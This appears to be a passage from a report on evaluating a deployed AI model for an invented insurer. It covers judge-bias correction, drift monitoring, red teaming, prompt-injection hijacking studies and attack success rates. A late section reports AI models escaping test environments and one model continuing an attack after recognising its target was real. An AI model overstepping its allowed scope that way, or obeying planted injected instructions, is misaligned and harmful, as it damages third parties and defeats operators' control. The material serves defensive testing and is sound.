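flagged share = fault rate × sensitivity + (1 − fault rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true fault rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

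Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The paper counts correct answers where the insurer counts faults, so the paper's sensitivity is the insurer's specificity.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the insurer's 10,000 daily answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true fault rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The judge catches 320 of the 400 faulty answers and misses 80. It also wrongly flags 480 of the 9,600 sound answers, so 60% of its 800 flags are false alarms. A manager who reported the raw 8% would report twice the true rate, and staff who investigated every flag would spend most of their time on sound answers.

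The result depends heavily on specificity, because sound answers vastly outnumber faulty ones. If the real specificity were 97%, the same 8% would mean a fault rate of 6.5%. If it were 93%, the fault rate would be only 1.4%. A random sample of 600 human-graded answers would contain about 576 sound ones, enough to estimate the specificity to within about 1.8 points either way, but not enough to rule out either fault rate with much confidence.

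The insurer could also estimate the fault rate directly from the same 600 human grades, without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out that the corrected judge is more precise than this only if it is very accurate, and that it helps most when about half the answers are faulty. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though one was on another test. At the insurer's fault rate of 4%, the human grades alone are clearly more precise.

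Prediction-powered inference does better by combining the human grades with the judge's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) defines the estimate as the share of all answers that the judge flags, minus the judge's average error in the human-graded sample. Suppose graders find faults in 5% of the 600 sampled answers, and the judge flags 9% of the same answers. The judge overstates the rate by 4 points, so if it flags 8% of all answers, the estimate is 4%. This is lower than the graders' 5% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full log, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of faulty answers.

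In this simple form, a mediocre judge can add more noise than information. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts agree less with the graders'. In the example, the best weight is about 0.39, so the estimate drops to 4.6%, a fall of 0.39 points instead of a full point. The table compares the methods for the insurer, with 600 random human grades and a judge that reads all 10,000 answers.

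| Method | Typical error in the estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw flagged share | 4 points too high, however many answers it reads |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | within about 2.5 points either way |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple form | within about 1.9 points |
| Human grades alone | within about 1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted form | within about 1.3 points |

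The judge therefore provides a modest gain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and is too poor if it is below 0.2. The figure for the insurer's judge is 0.29, which makes 600 human grades as informative as about 830. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades. That minimum is far too low for a system with few faults, because a sample of 15 answers from the insurer's assistant would probably contain none.

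Firms often skip the correction because their judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo's simulations show why this is unsafe. On rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement between judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error but a small constant bias, the bias looks like a real difference over thousands of answers. For yes-or-no verdicts like the insurer's, higher agreement reduced the risk but never removed it.

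### When the corrections themselves go out of date

The two corrections fail under different conditions. Suppose the insurer measured its judge in spring, and by autumn the true fault rate has risen from 4% to 10%. The judge now flags 12.5% of answers. If its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the first formula still gives the correct rate, (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. Prediction-powered inference with the spring grades subtracts the judge's average error in spring, 4 percentage points, and gives 8.5%. This is too low because the average error depends on how many faults there are. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for the older formula. The insurer can avoid the problem by grading a fresh sample in each period.

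The older formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the answers. This weakness matters most when a firm changes its model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference, with separate human grades for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

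Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics it scored higher, 0.40 and 0.52, so a firm should also measure its judge separately on each kind of question that matters. The insurer's invented judge scores 0.75, higher than either of Fiedler's judges scored in these two subjects, so a real judge could easily be worse.

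These were small models tested on only a few exam subjects, so the size of the errors may be different in insurance, but the practical conclusion still applies. When the insurer replaces the model behind its assistant, it needs people to grade the new model's answers before it trusts the judge's count again. The insurer may also have to replace the judge, which is usually a rented model too, because its provider can change or retire it. Replacing the judge takes less work because, as Fiedler notes, the insurer can run the new judge over answers that people have already graded, provided it kept them.

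### What can change

A rise in the fault rate can come from any of the three kinds of drift, and each needs a different response.

The inputs may change. After a storm, questions about whether the policy covers a particular loss might rise from 10% of requests to 40%. If the assistant still gets 10% of these and 3.3% of the others wrong, its overall fault rate climbs from 4% to 6%, even though the system is the same. The insurer can identify this cause by checking that the fault rate within each group of questions has stayed the same. It can also track the mix of topics, languages and message lengths without grading any answers. NIST suggests statistical tests of whether inputs and outputs in live use differ from those in testing, with alerts when they do.

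The provider or the insurer may change the system in a way that makes its answers worse while the inputs look the same. Rerunning old questions is the best way to check for this.

The correct answer to a question may also change. If the insurer shortens the deadline for reporting a burglary from 30 days to 14, the answer "30 days" becomes wrong, even though neither the questions nor the assistant has changed. A monitor that only compares today's data with last month's will not detect the error, and the model judge will mark the outdated answer correct if it still has the old policy wording. The only protection is to routinely have whoever changes a policy term also update the assistant's documents, the judge's copy and any stored correct answers.

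### Testing a change

A reference set is a fixed collection of test cases with agreed correct answers, which the firm reruns after every change. The insurer might collect 400 real questions, with names removed, including some that the assistant once got wrong. Many can have short answers that software can check, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer should also run the set on a schedule, because the provider may change something without notice.

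The firm learns most from the set when it compares versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 13 of the 400 cases wrong and the new one gets 23 wrong. Treated as two separate samples, these results are not clearly different, since chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. But both versions answered the same questions, so the firm can set aside the 372 cases both got right and the 8 both got wrong, which don't show which version is better. In the remaining 20 cases, the new version fixed 5 old faults and introduced 15 new ones.

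If the two versions were equally good, each of the 20 cases would be equally likely to go either way. The version of McNemar's test that Arawjo recommends for small yes-or-no comparisons then puts the chance of a split as uneven as 15 to 5 at about 3%. Random variation between runs also makes some cases flip, but should flip about as many in each direction. Running each case several times shows which ones are unstable. Whatever the test result, the 15 new faults are worth reading one by one because they may share a cause.

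Reference sets become less informative as people use them. If developers adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes all 400 cases, passing no longer shows how it will handle new questions. The insurer should keep part of the set away from the people who adjust the assistant. It should also keep some of the graded answers it uses to check its model judge away from the people who adjust the judge. Arawjo notes that tools for building model judges rarely separate the answers used to adjust a judge from those used to test it. A reference set also does not give the fault rate, because its cases are not a random sample of live traffic.

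Where the provider offers fixed model versions, the insurer should name one in its settings instead of accepting whichever is newest. It can then test a new version before customers see it. A fixed version keeps the model the same, but the provider's servers, where Anthropic's 2025 faults arose, may still change.

A gradual rollout adds protection against faults that no test case covers. The insurer could send 5% of customers, chosen at random, to the new version and compare graded answers from both groups over the same days, so that a storm would affect both groups alike. If the new version had a fault rate of 8%, its 500 answers a day would include about 20 more faults than the old version would have made, compared with 400 more if all customers had been moved at once. Each customer should stay with one version during the test so that no conversation mixes the two.

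When a provider announces that it will retire a version, the insurer has to run these tests whether or not it wants a change. It should run the old and new versions side by side before the retirement date, because afterwards it can't get new answers from the old one. It should keep the old version's answers with their human grades, test the judge on the new version's answers, and allow time to rewrite instructions that suited the old model. If no other version passes, it may have to return some of the work to its staff.

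### How small a change can a firm detect?

A firm can detect changes that come without warning only by sampling outputs regularly, and it may still miss them. A control chart plots the fault rate over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. NIST lists control limits as one way to detect anomalies in a deployed system.

Suppose the insurer grades 600 random answers each week and its normal fault rate is 4%. It expects 24 faults, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 4.8. The limits on a chart are usually three standard deviations from the normal level, which puts the upper limit here at about 38 faults. This limit would produce a false alarm for too many faults about once in eight years, while a 5% test every week would produce two or three false alarms a year.

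If the fault rate suddenly doubled to 8%, the chart would have a better than 90% chance of showing it in the first week. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance in any one week would be only about 6%, and the insurer would wait about four months on average for the chart to show it. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week, catches slow changes sooner but still needs many weeks of data. Separate charts for different types of question also help, because a single misread clause can produce many faults in one area and barely change the total.

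The limits come from arithmetic that no monitoring software can avoid. To compare two periods with fault rates p₁ and p₂, a firm needs roughly this many graded outputs in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants stand for a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Telling a 4% rate of faulty answers from an 8% rate takes about 550 outputs in each period, less than a week's grading. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 in each period, or eleven weeks' grading. Yet at 10,000 answers a day, a rise from 4% to 5% means 100 more customers a day get a faulty answer. The claims assistant makes only about 1,000 recommendations a month, so even if experts graded every one, detecting that rise would take nearly seven months of recommendations in each period.

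A model judge can remove much of this delay. When the fault rate rises from 4% to 5%, the share of outputs flagged by the insurer's judge rises from 8% to 8.75%. Because the judge's verdicts are noisy, it would need about 21,400 outputs in each period to detect the difference, but it reads that many in just over two days. The true number is higher because many customers ask the same question, so the answers they receive are not independent.

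This works only while the judge stays the same. If its specificity slipped from 95% to 94%, the corrected fault rate would appear to rise from 4% to 5.3% even though the assistant had not changed. A rise is therefore a warning rather than proof, and people should check it by grading a fresh random sample of answers. The insurer has to decide beforehand how large a rise it needs to catch, because that determines how much grading it pays for. Managers should take the same arithmetic into account when they set limits on the fault rate.

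### Thumbs-down clicks, complaints and stated confidence

Many firms would like to replace grading with signals they already have, such as thumbs-down clicks. These cost nothing, but they record only whether a customer liked an answer. Suppose customers click thumbs-down on 3% of faulty answers and 1% of sound ones. If the insurer gives 400 faulty answers and 9,600 sound ones a day, it gets 12 clicks on the faulty answers and 96 on the sound ones, or 108 in total. If the number of faulty answers doubles to 800 and the daily volume stays the same, the total rises only to 116. Chance alone moves the total by about 10 from day to day, so the insurer would probably not notice the change.

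The clicks are still useful for finding faults. In this example, 11% of the answers with a click are faulty, nearly three times the usual rate, so a grader looking for faults should start there. The insurer can treat these answers as another high-risk group, as long as it weights them by their small share of traffic. It should not train or select a system on clicks alone, as OpenAI's experience with its over-agreeable model shows.

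Complaints give more detail, and a single one can reveal a serious fault. The number of complaints is as unreliable a guide to quality for the insurer as it was for the providers, and customers don't complain about answers that overstate their coverage until the insurer refuses to pay. A sudden rise in complaints is still a good reason to grade more answers that week.

A firm can also ask the assistant how sure it is of each answer, but the reply is more text from the same model and needs checking too. The usual check is whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An assistant with a 4% fault rate could pass this check by giving every answer 96% confidence, which would not help anyone find the faults. The insurer needs to know whether faulty answers get lower confidence than sound ones, and only its graded sample can show that. If they do, the insurer can send the least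 certain answers to staff. If it then changes the model, it has to check again.

### The privacy cost of reading outputs

All this depends on people reading customers' conversations. A question about travel cover may mention a cancer diagnosis, and a claim file may contain bank details and photographs of somebody's home. Graders who read 600 of the week's 70,000 answers see less than 1% of them, but the extra cases from high-risk groups are often the most personal.

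The insurer can remove names, addresses and account numbers before grading, limit access to a few trained people, record who reads what, and delete the text after a fixed period. Removing more detail protects customers better but makes grading less reliable. For example, a grader who cannot see the date of an accident cannot tell whether the claim came in on time. In the NIST survey of monitoring, Rao and colleagues cite researchers who describe this trade-off between privacy and level of detail, as well as a warning that timestamps and descriptions of activity can identify a person even without a name.

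With a model judge, fewer people read the conversations, but the judge reads far more of them. If the insurer uses a judge from a second provider, to avoid any preference for the assistant's own model, every customer's text goes to another company. Rao and colleagues also quote researchers who point out that activity logs can contain personal data that a firm may not legally share without consent. The insurer should settle this in its contracts and customer notices before it starts using the judge. It could run a judge on its own machines, or send only a random tenth of the answers to the second provider. With 1,000 judged answers a day, the insurer would need about three weeks in each period to detect a rise from 4% to 5%, and less than two days to detect a doubling to 8%.

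## What does adversarial testing find that ordinary testing misses?

Ordinary testing estimates how often a system fails on the inputs it usually receives. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people try to make the system fail so that they find its weaknesses before someone else does. A system can pass an ordinary test and still be easy to attack, because attackers look for inputs that make it fail.

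Suppose one request in a million is worded in a way that makes the invented insurer's assistant reveal another customer's data. At 10,000 requests a day, honest customers would cause such a leak by accident about once every 100 days. Graders who read 600 random answers a week would have about a 3% chance of seeing such a leak in a year. But someone who discovers a wording that works can use it every day and share it.

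In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Attackers talked the assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. According to Meta's breach notice, the abuse lasted for months (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). It affected more than 20,000 accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. Meta announced a fix on 1 June. A test with honest customers would probably have missed the problem, because they would have asked for their own accounts back and got them.

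### Why models confuse instructions with data

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the system, while in an indirect one, the attacker plants them in something the system will read later, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. The user in an indirect attack may be honest and see nothing wrong. The insurer faces direct attacks mainly through its customer chat and indirect ones through its claim files. For example, a garage could plant an instruction in a repair invoice without the claimant's knowledge.

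*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes indirect injection as the latest form of an old problem in computer security. Databases have had the same weakness, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command.

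A language model receives everything through one channel, as continuous text. Providers mark which parts come from the operator and train the model to give those parts priority. This training produces a strong tendency to obey the right instructions, but the model can still fail to do so, and an attacker only needs to exploit those failures.

A filter that deleted every instruction from the incoming text would remove information the claims handler needs. If a letter asks the insurer to pay the garage directly, the handler has to know, so the assistant must report the request without obeying it.

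Better models and filters reduce the risk of prompt injection, but nobody has shown how to eliminate it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises firms to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, and that it can reveal any private information in its input. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

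### A test of the insurer's assistant

Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues at the company recommend starting with the harm a failure could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Testers who begin with a list of known attacks tend to find weaknesses that matter little to the business.

The insurer would therefore first list what it needs to protect, including the money it pays out, its customers' medical and financial details, and the fair treatment of honest claimants. It would then consider who might attack. A claimant who inflates a bill has only one file to submit and might gain a few hundred pounds, while a gang can submit dozens of files and compare the results. An employee knows which recommendations the handlers rarely question. Microsoft's testers also act as ordinary users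 who cause a failure by accident, because such failures do just as much damage.

Next, the testers list every text that reaches the model and who can write or change it. Anybody can write an invoice, for example, while only staff can change the policy documents. The testers should list photographs too. Microsoft's team tested one model that usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the requests arrived in an image. Testing the model alone would have missed another serious weakness the team found, which came from an outdated piece of ordinary software in a video application.

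Testers have to define a breach before they attack. Revealing another person's data in the customer chat is clearly a breach. Breaches are harder to identify with claims, because the assistant sometimes recommends paying a bad claim even without an attack. A tester could take a claim that the insurer should refuse and run it 20 times without the planted text and 20 times with it. If the assistant recommends payment in none of the runs without the planted text and 12 of the runs with it, the planted text is almost certainly the cause.

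Using a model to score breaches requires the same care as using one to judge anything else. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could get harmful content out of the models, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different vendors confirmed it. When a breach involves an action, such as sending a file, ordinary software can check whether the action took place.

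Both people and programs make these attempts, and skilled people are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence against prompt injection, seven specialists cost about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, at about $52 per success.

Programs can try many more variations of an attack than people can, and recent programs are often better at attacking. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded on the first try in 28.6% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5. People attacking the same model in a public competition succeeded in 1.0% of their attempts. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the human figure includes beginners' first guesses. OpenAI's automated attacker also outperformed human testers on scenarios from that competition, although *GPT-Red*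 (2026) warns that this does not make it better than people in general.

People still need to decide what to attack and to judge specialised results. For example, only somebody who knows insurance can tell whether an answer has misapplied an exclusion. Testers should also hold whole conversations with the assistant, because testing single requests can miss what a patient attacker achieves. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tried 176 harmful tasks on AI agents. Petersen, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, reports that some models completed about twice as many when the attacker built up to the goal over several requests.

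A long list of successful attacks can mislead, because a program may find the same weakness thousands of times. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. The insurer should group successful attacks by cause and count the causes.

The testers then rate each weakness, mainly by the harm it could do, then by how reliably the attack works, how much skill it takes and whether staff would notice. An attack that extracts another customer's medical history in 1% of attempts is therefore more serious than one that embarrasses the insurer by making the assistant write a rude poem in 80% of attempts. The insurer should fix both weaknesses, but it should take the function that exposes medical histories offline until somebody repairs it.

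A repair may involve new instructions, a filter, less access to data, or a check by ordinary software, such as a rule that no recommendation can exceed the sum insured. Several layers usually work better than one. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had a multi-step defence. Some of that gap is probably due to players running out of time or interest.

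After the repair, the testers run the old attacks again and then invent new ones. They also rerun the reference set, because a filter that stops every attack may also stop honest customers who write in an unusual way. Microsoft's team repeats this cycle of breaking and fixing several times, since a repair can introduce a new weakness. The insurer has to test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents the assistant can read. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that several frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act, also call for continuous, documented testing.

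### What large tests have found

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published one of the clearest demonstrations of what ordinary testing misses in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings, chat messages and bank payments. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and comes across text that an attacker has planted to make it do something else. A hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

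The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The most effective known attack worked in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the email-and-calendar tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The most effective new attack worked in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the firm.

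The model is now obsolete, but the increase from 11% to 81% still matters to anyone who buys a test, because a tester who runs only published attacks may be measuring how well the provider has trained its model against those attacks.

CAISI also showed why an average can hide the most serious problem. The average success rate was 57% across five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than average, but a firm would be unwise to worry about it less for that reason.

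In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for attacking AI systems, held a much larger, month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including finance, healthcare and customer support. They could not see which model they were attacking. Software judged each submission first, and experts at government institutes decided appeals.

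The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and they broke every model. The paper reports higher success rates, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, probably because it divides by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. Since indirect attacks succeeded more often, the insurer should spend more of its testing time on claim files than on the chat window.

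The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. The attacks achieved 20% to 60% of their goals with one attempt per goal, depending on the model, and nearly all of them with ten attempts against most models. More capable models were not reliably safer. These figures show what an attacker could do with a good collection of proven attacks, which most dishonest claimants don't have.

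A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack now had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout, so the participants were not running out of attacks. Because the agent can hide what it did, a handler at the insurer may see a well-argued recommendation with no sign that somebody has tampered with it.

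Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this type. Participants could see the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, and a real attacker would have to find that out. But participants could send only one message, so the results do not cover attackers who can adapt to the agent's replies.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A firm that tests a strong model with attacks developed against an old, weak one will therefore get a reassuring result that is little evidence of security. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

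The best models have improved a lot since then. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as did 2.0% of attackers given 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the 2.0% with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though it was testing its own product.

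Results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The insurer cannot apply a provider's reported figure to its own assistant, which has different instructions, documents and filters.

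*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried well-known published attacks on newer models, and all 40 attempts failed. The paper attributes this to providers training the models to reject attacks that resemble the hand-written ones, but says unfamiliar phrasing may still work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) supports this. Less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but the paper's results with a group of cooperating attack programs suggest that the best models may still be vulnerable to newer, more complex attacks.

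### How small chances add up

An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. A low rate is less comforting when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

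Independence here means that every attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened in the others. Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 types of claim, of which one always lets the attack through and 99 never do. An attacker who picks one type at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries each type once is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can also do better than the formula predicts.

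The table compares measured results with the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the tests described above.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |
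| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

The measured figure is lower than the formula's in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts still raise the risk a lot, about tenfold for Opus 5.

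If 10 of the insurer's 1,000 monthly claims carried a planted instruction, each with an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would work within a year. The insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how often one customer may resubmit a document. It can also have staff investigate failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that they can stop a suspected attacker after three files instead of a hundred. Once a file gets through, however, a gang can copy it, and its next attempt has much more than a 1% chance of working.

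### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testers learn when no attack succeeds. If an attack succeeded in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no success in 299 independent attempts would be just under 5% (0.99²⁹⁹), so 299 failed attempts are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing to the same standard that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failed attempts. By this arithmetic, Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if they were a random sample of what attackers will try.

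Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If 520 attempts at an attack all fail, the odds that its success rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same 520 failures raise the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. Clean results are therefore useful for assessing common failures but nearly worthless for rare, disastrous ones. Kaur works for a security vendor's research lab, but anyone can check the calculation.

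All of this assumes that the attempts resemble what real attackers will do. CAISI's new attacks show how badly that assumption can fail, since no number of clean runs with the old attacks would have revealed them. Kaur's answer is to use better attacks rather than more of them. In one of the paper's examples, a skilled campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure.

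Critics have doubted for years that firms use the method this carefully. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry use and found little agreement on what counts as red teaming. It concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that protects nobody. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) supports public red teaming but concedes that the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure the security of AI agents.

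The success rates reported from adversarial testing are particularly open to criticism. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare success rates that measure different things. One team may count an attack as successful if it works once in ten tries, and another only if it works the first time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results also vary with who is on the testing team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of testing they do, and a team can miss whole classes of risk. Published success rates for attacks on computer-operating agents support this, ranging from 13% to 98%.

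Defenders of red teaming usually reply that it is meant to find flaws, not to prove their absence. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarking for this reason, and say that the work of securing an AI system never ends. In their view, the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain from it. This defence answers the critics when a test does find a flaw. If a tester can repeatedly make the assistant recommend a fraudulent claim, the insurer has a problem whatever the theory behind the test. But the defence does not justify presenting a low attack success rate, or a test with no findings, as proof of safety.

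The insurer can avoid this by recording in the test report the model version and settings, the texts the testers could alter, the number of hours and attempts, the definition of a breach, and anything nobody had time to try. A board can weigh a statement like "Seven specialists found no way to change a recommendation in 144 hours", which it cannot do with "The assistant passed its red-team test". The insurer also has to act on what the testers find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming often lacks the mutual obligations of older security testing, in which the firm protects testers who act in good faith and tells them what happened to the flaws they reported.

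### When the test causes the loss

In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their own tests had done damage. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs.

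Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to break into fictional companies and that everything was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the test environment's supplier, they did have internet access. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

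The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had detected anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the company also paused AI training.

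Press reports treated the two companies' cases as similar. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude, too, "broke out" of its test environment. Anthropic disputes the comparison because its models used an open connection and did not have to defeat any barrier. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer test model stopped. The account is Anthropic's own, and at the time it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

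The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but show that the risk is real. An insurer's test is far less dangerous than those disclosed, because its assistant is not assigned to break into anything, but the test could still go wrong in ordinary ways. A forged test claim could enter the real queue and get paid, an automated attacker could send hundreds of emails to a real garage, or a successful attack could copy real medical records into a tester's notes.

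The insurer should therefore test a copy of the assistant, with invented customers and no connection to payments or outgoing email. Anthropic had relied on its partner's set-up, so the insurer should check the isolation itself before the first attack by trying to reach outside systems from inside the copy. The testers need a written list of the systems they may touch, and someone with the authority to stop the test has to watch the logs while it runs. The insurer also needs to tell the provider about the test, because the copy still sends its requests to the provider's servers, where a burst of attacks from a tester looks the same as one from a criminal.

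## How can a firm tell whether an AI system's decisions are good?

A firm has to compare an AI system's decisions with something outside the system, such as later events, expert judgement, or the results of similar cases decided another way. The comparison it needs depends on what the firm means by a good decision.

Suppose a customer claims £900 from the invented insurer for a stolen bicycle. The file contains a receipt, a police report and nothing suspicious, so the assistant recommends payment and the handler pays. Six months later the police discover that the customer had sold the bicycle. The recommendation was inaccurate because the claim was false, but it was a good decision given the information available. Recommending refusal because of the customer's postcode would have been a bad decision, even though it would, by luck, have been accurate.

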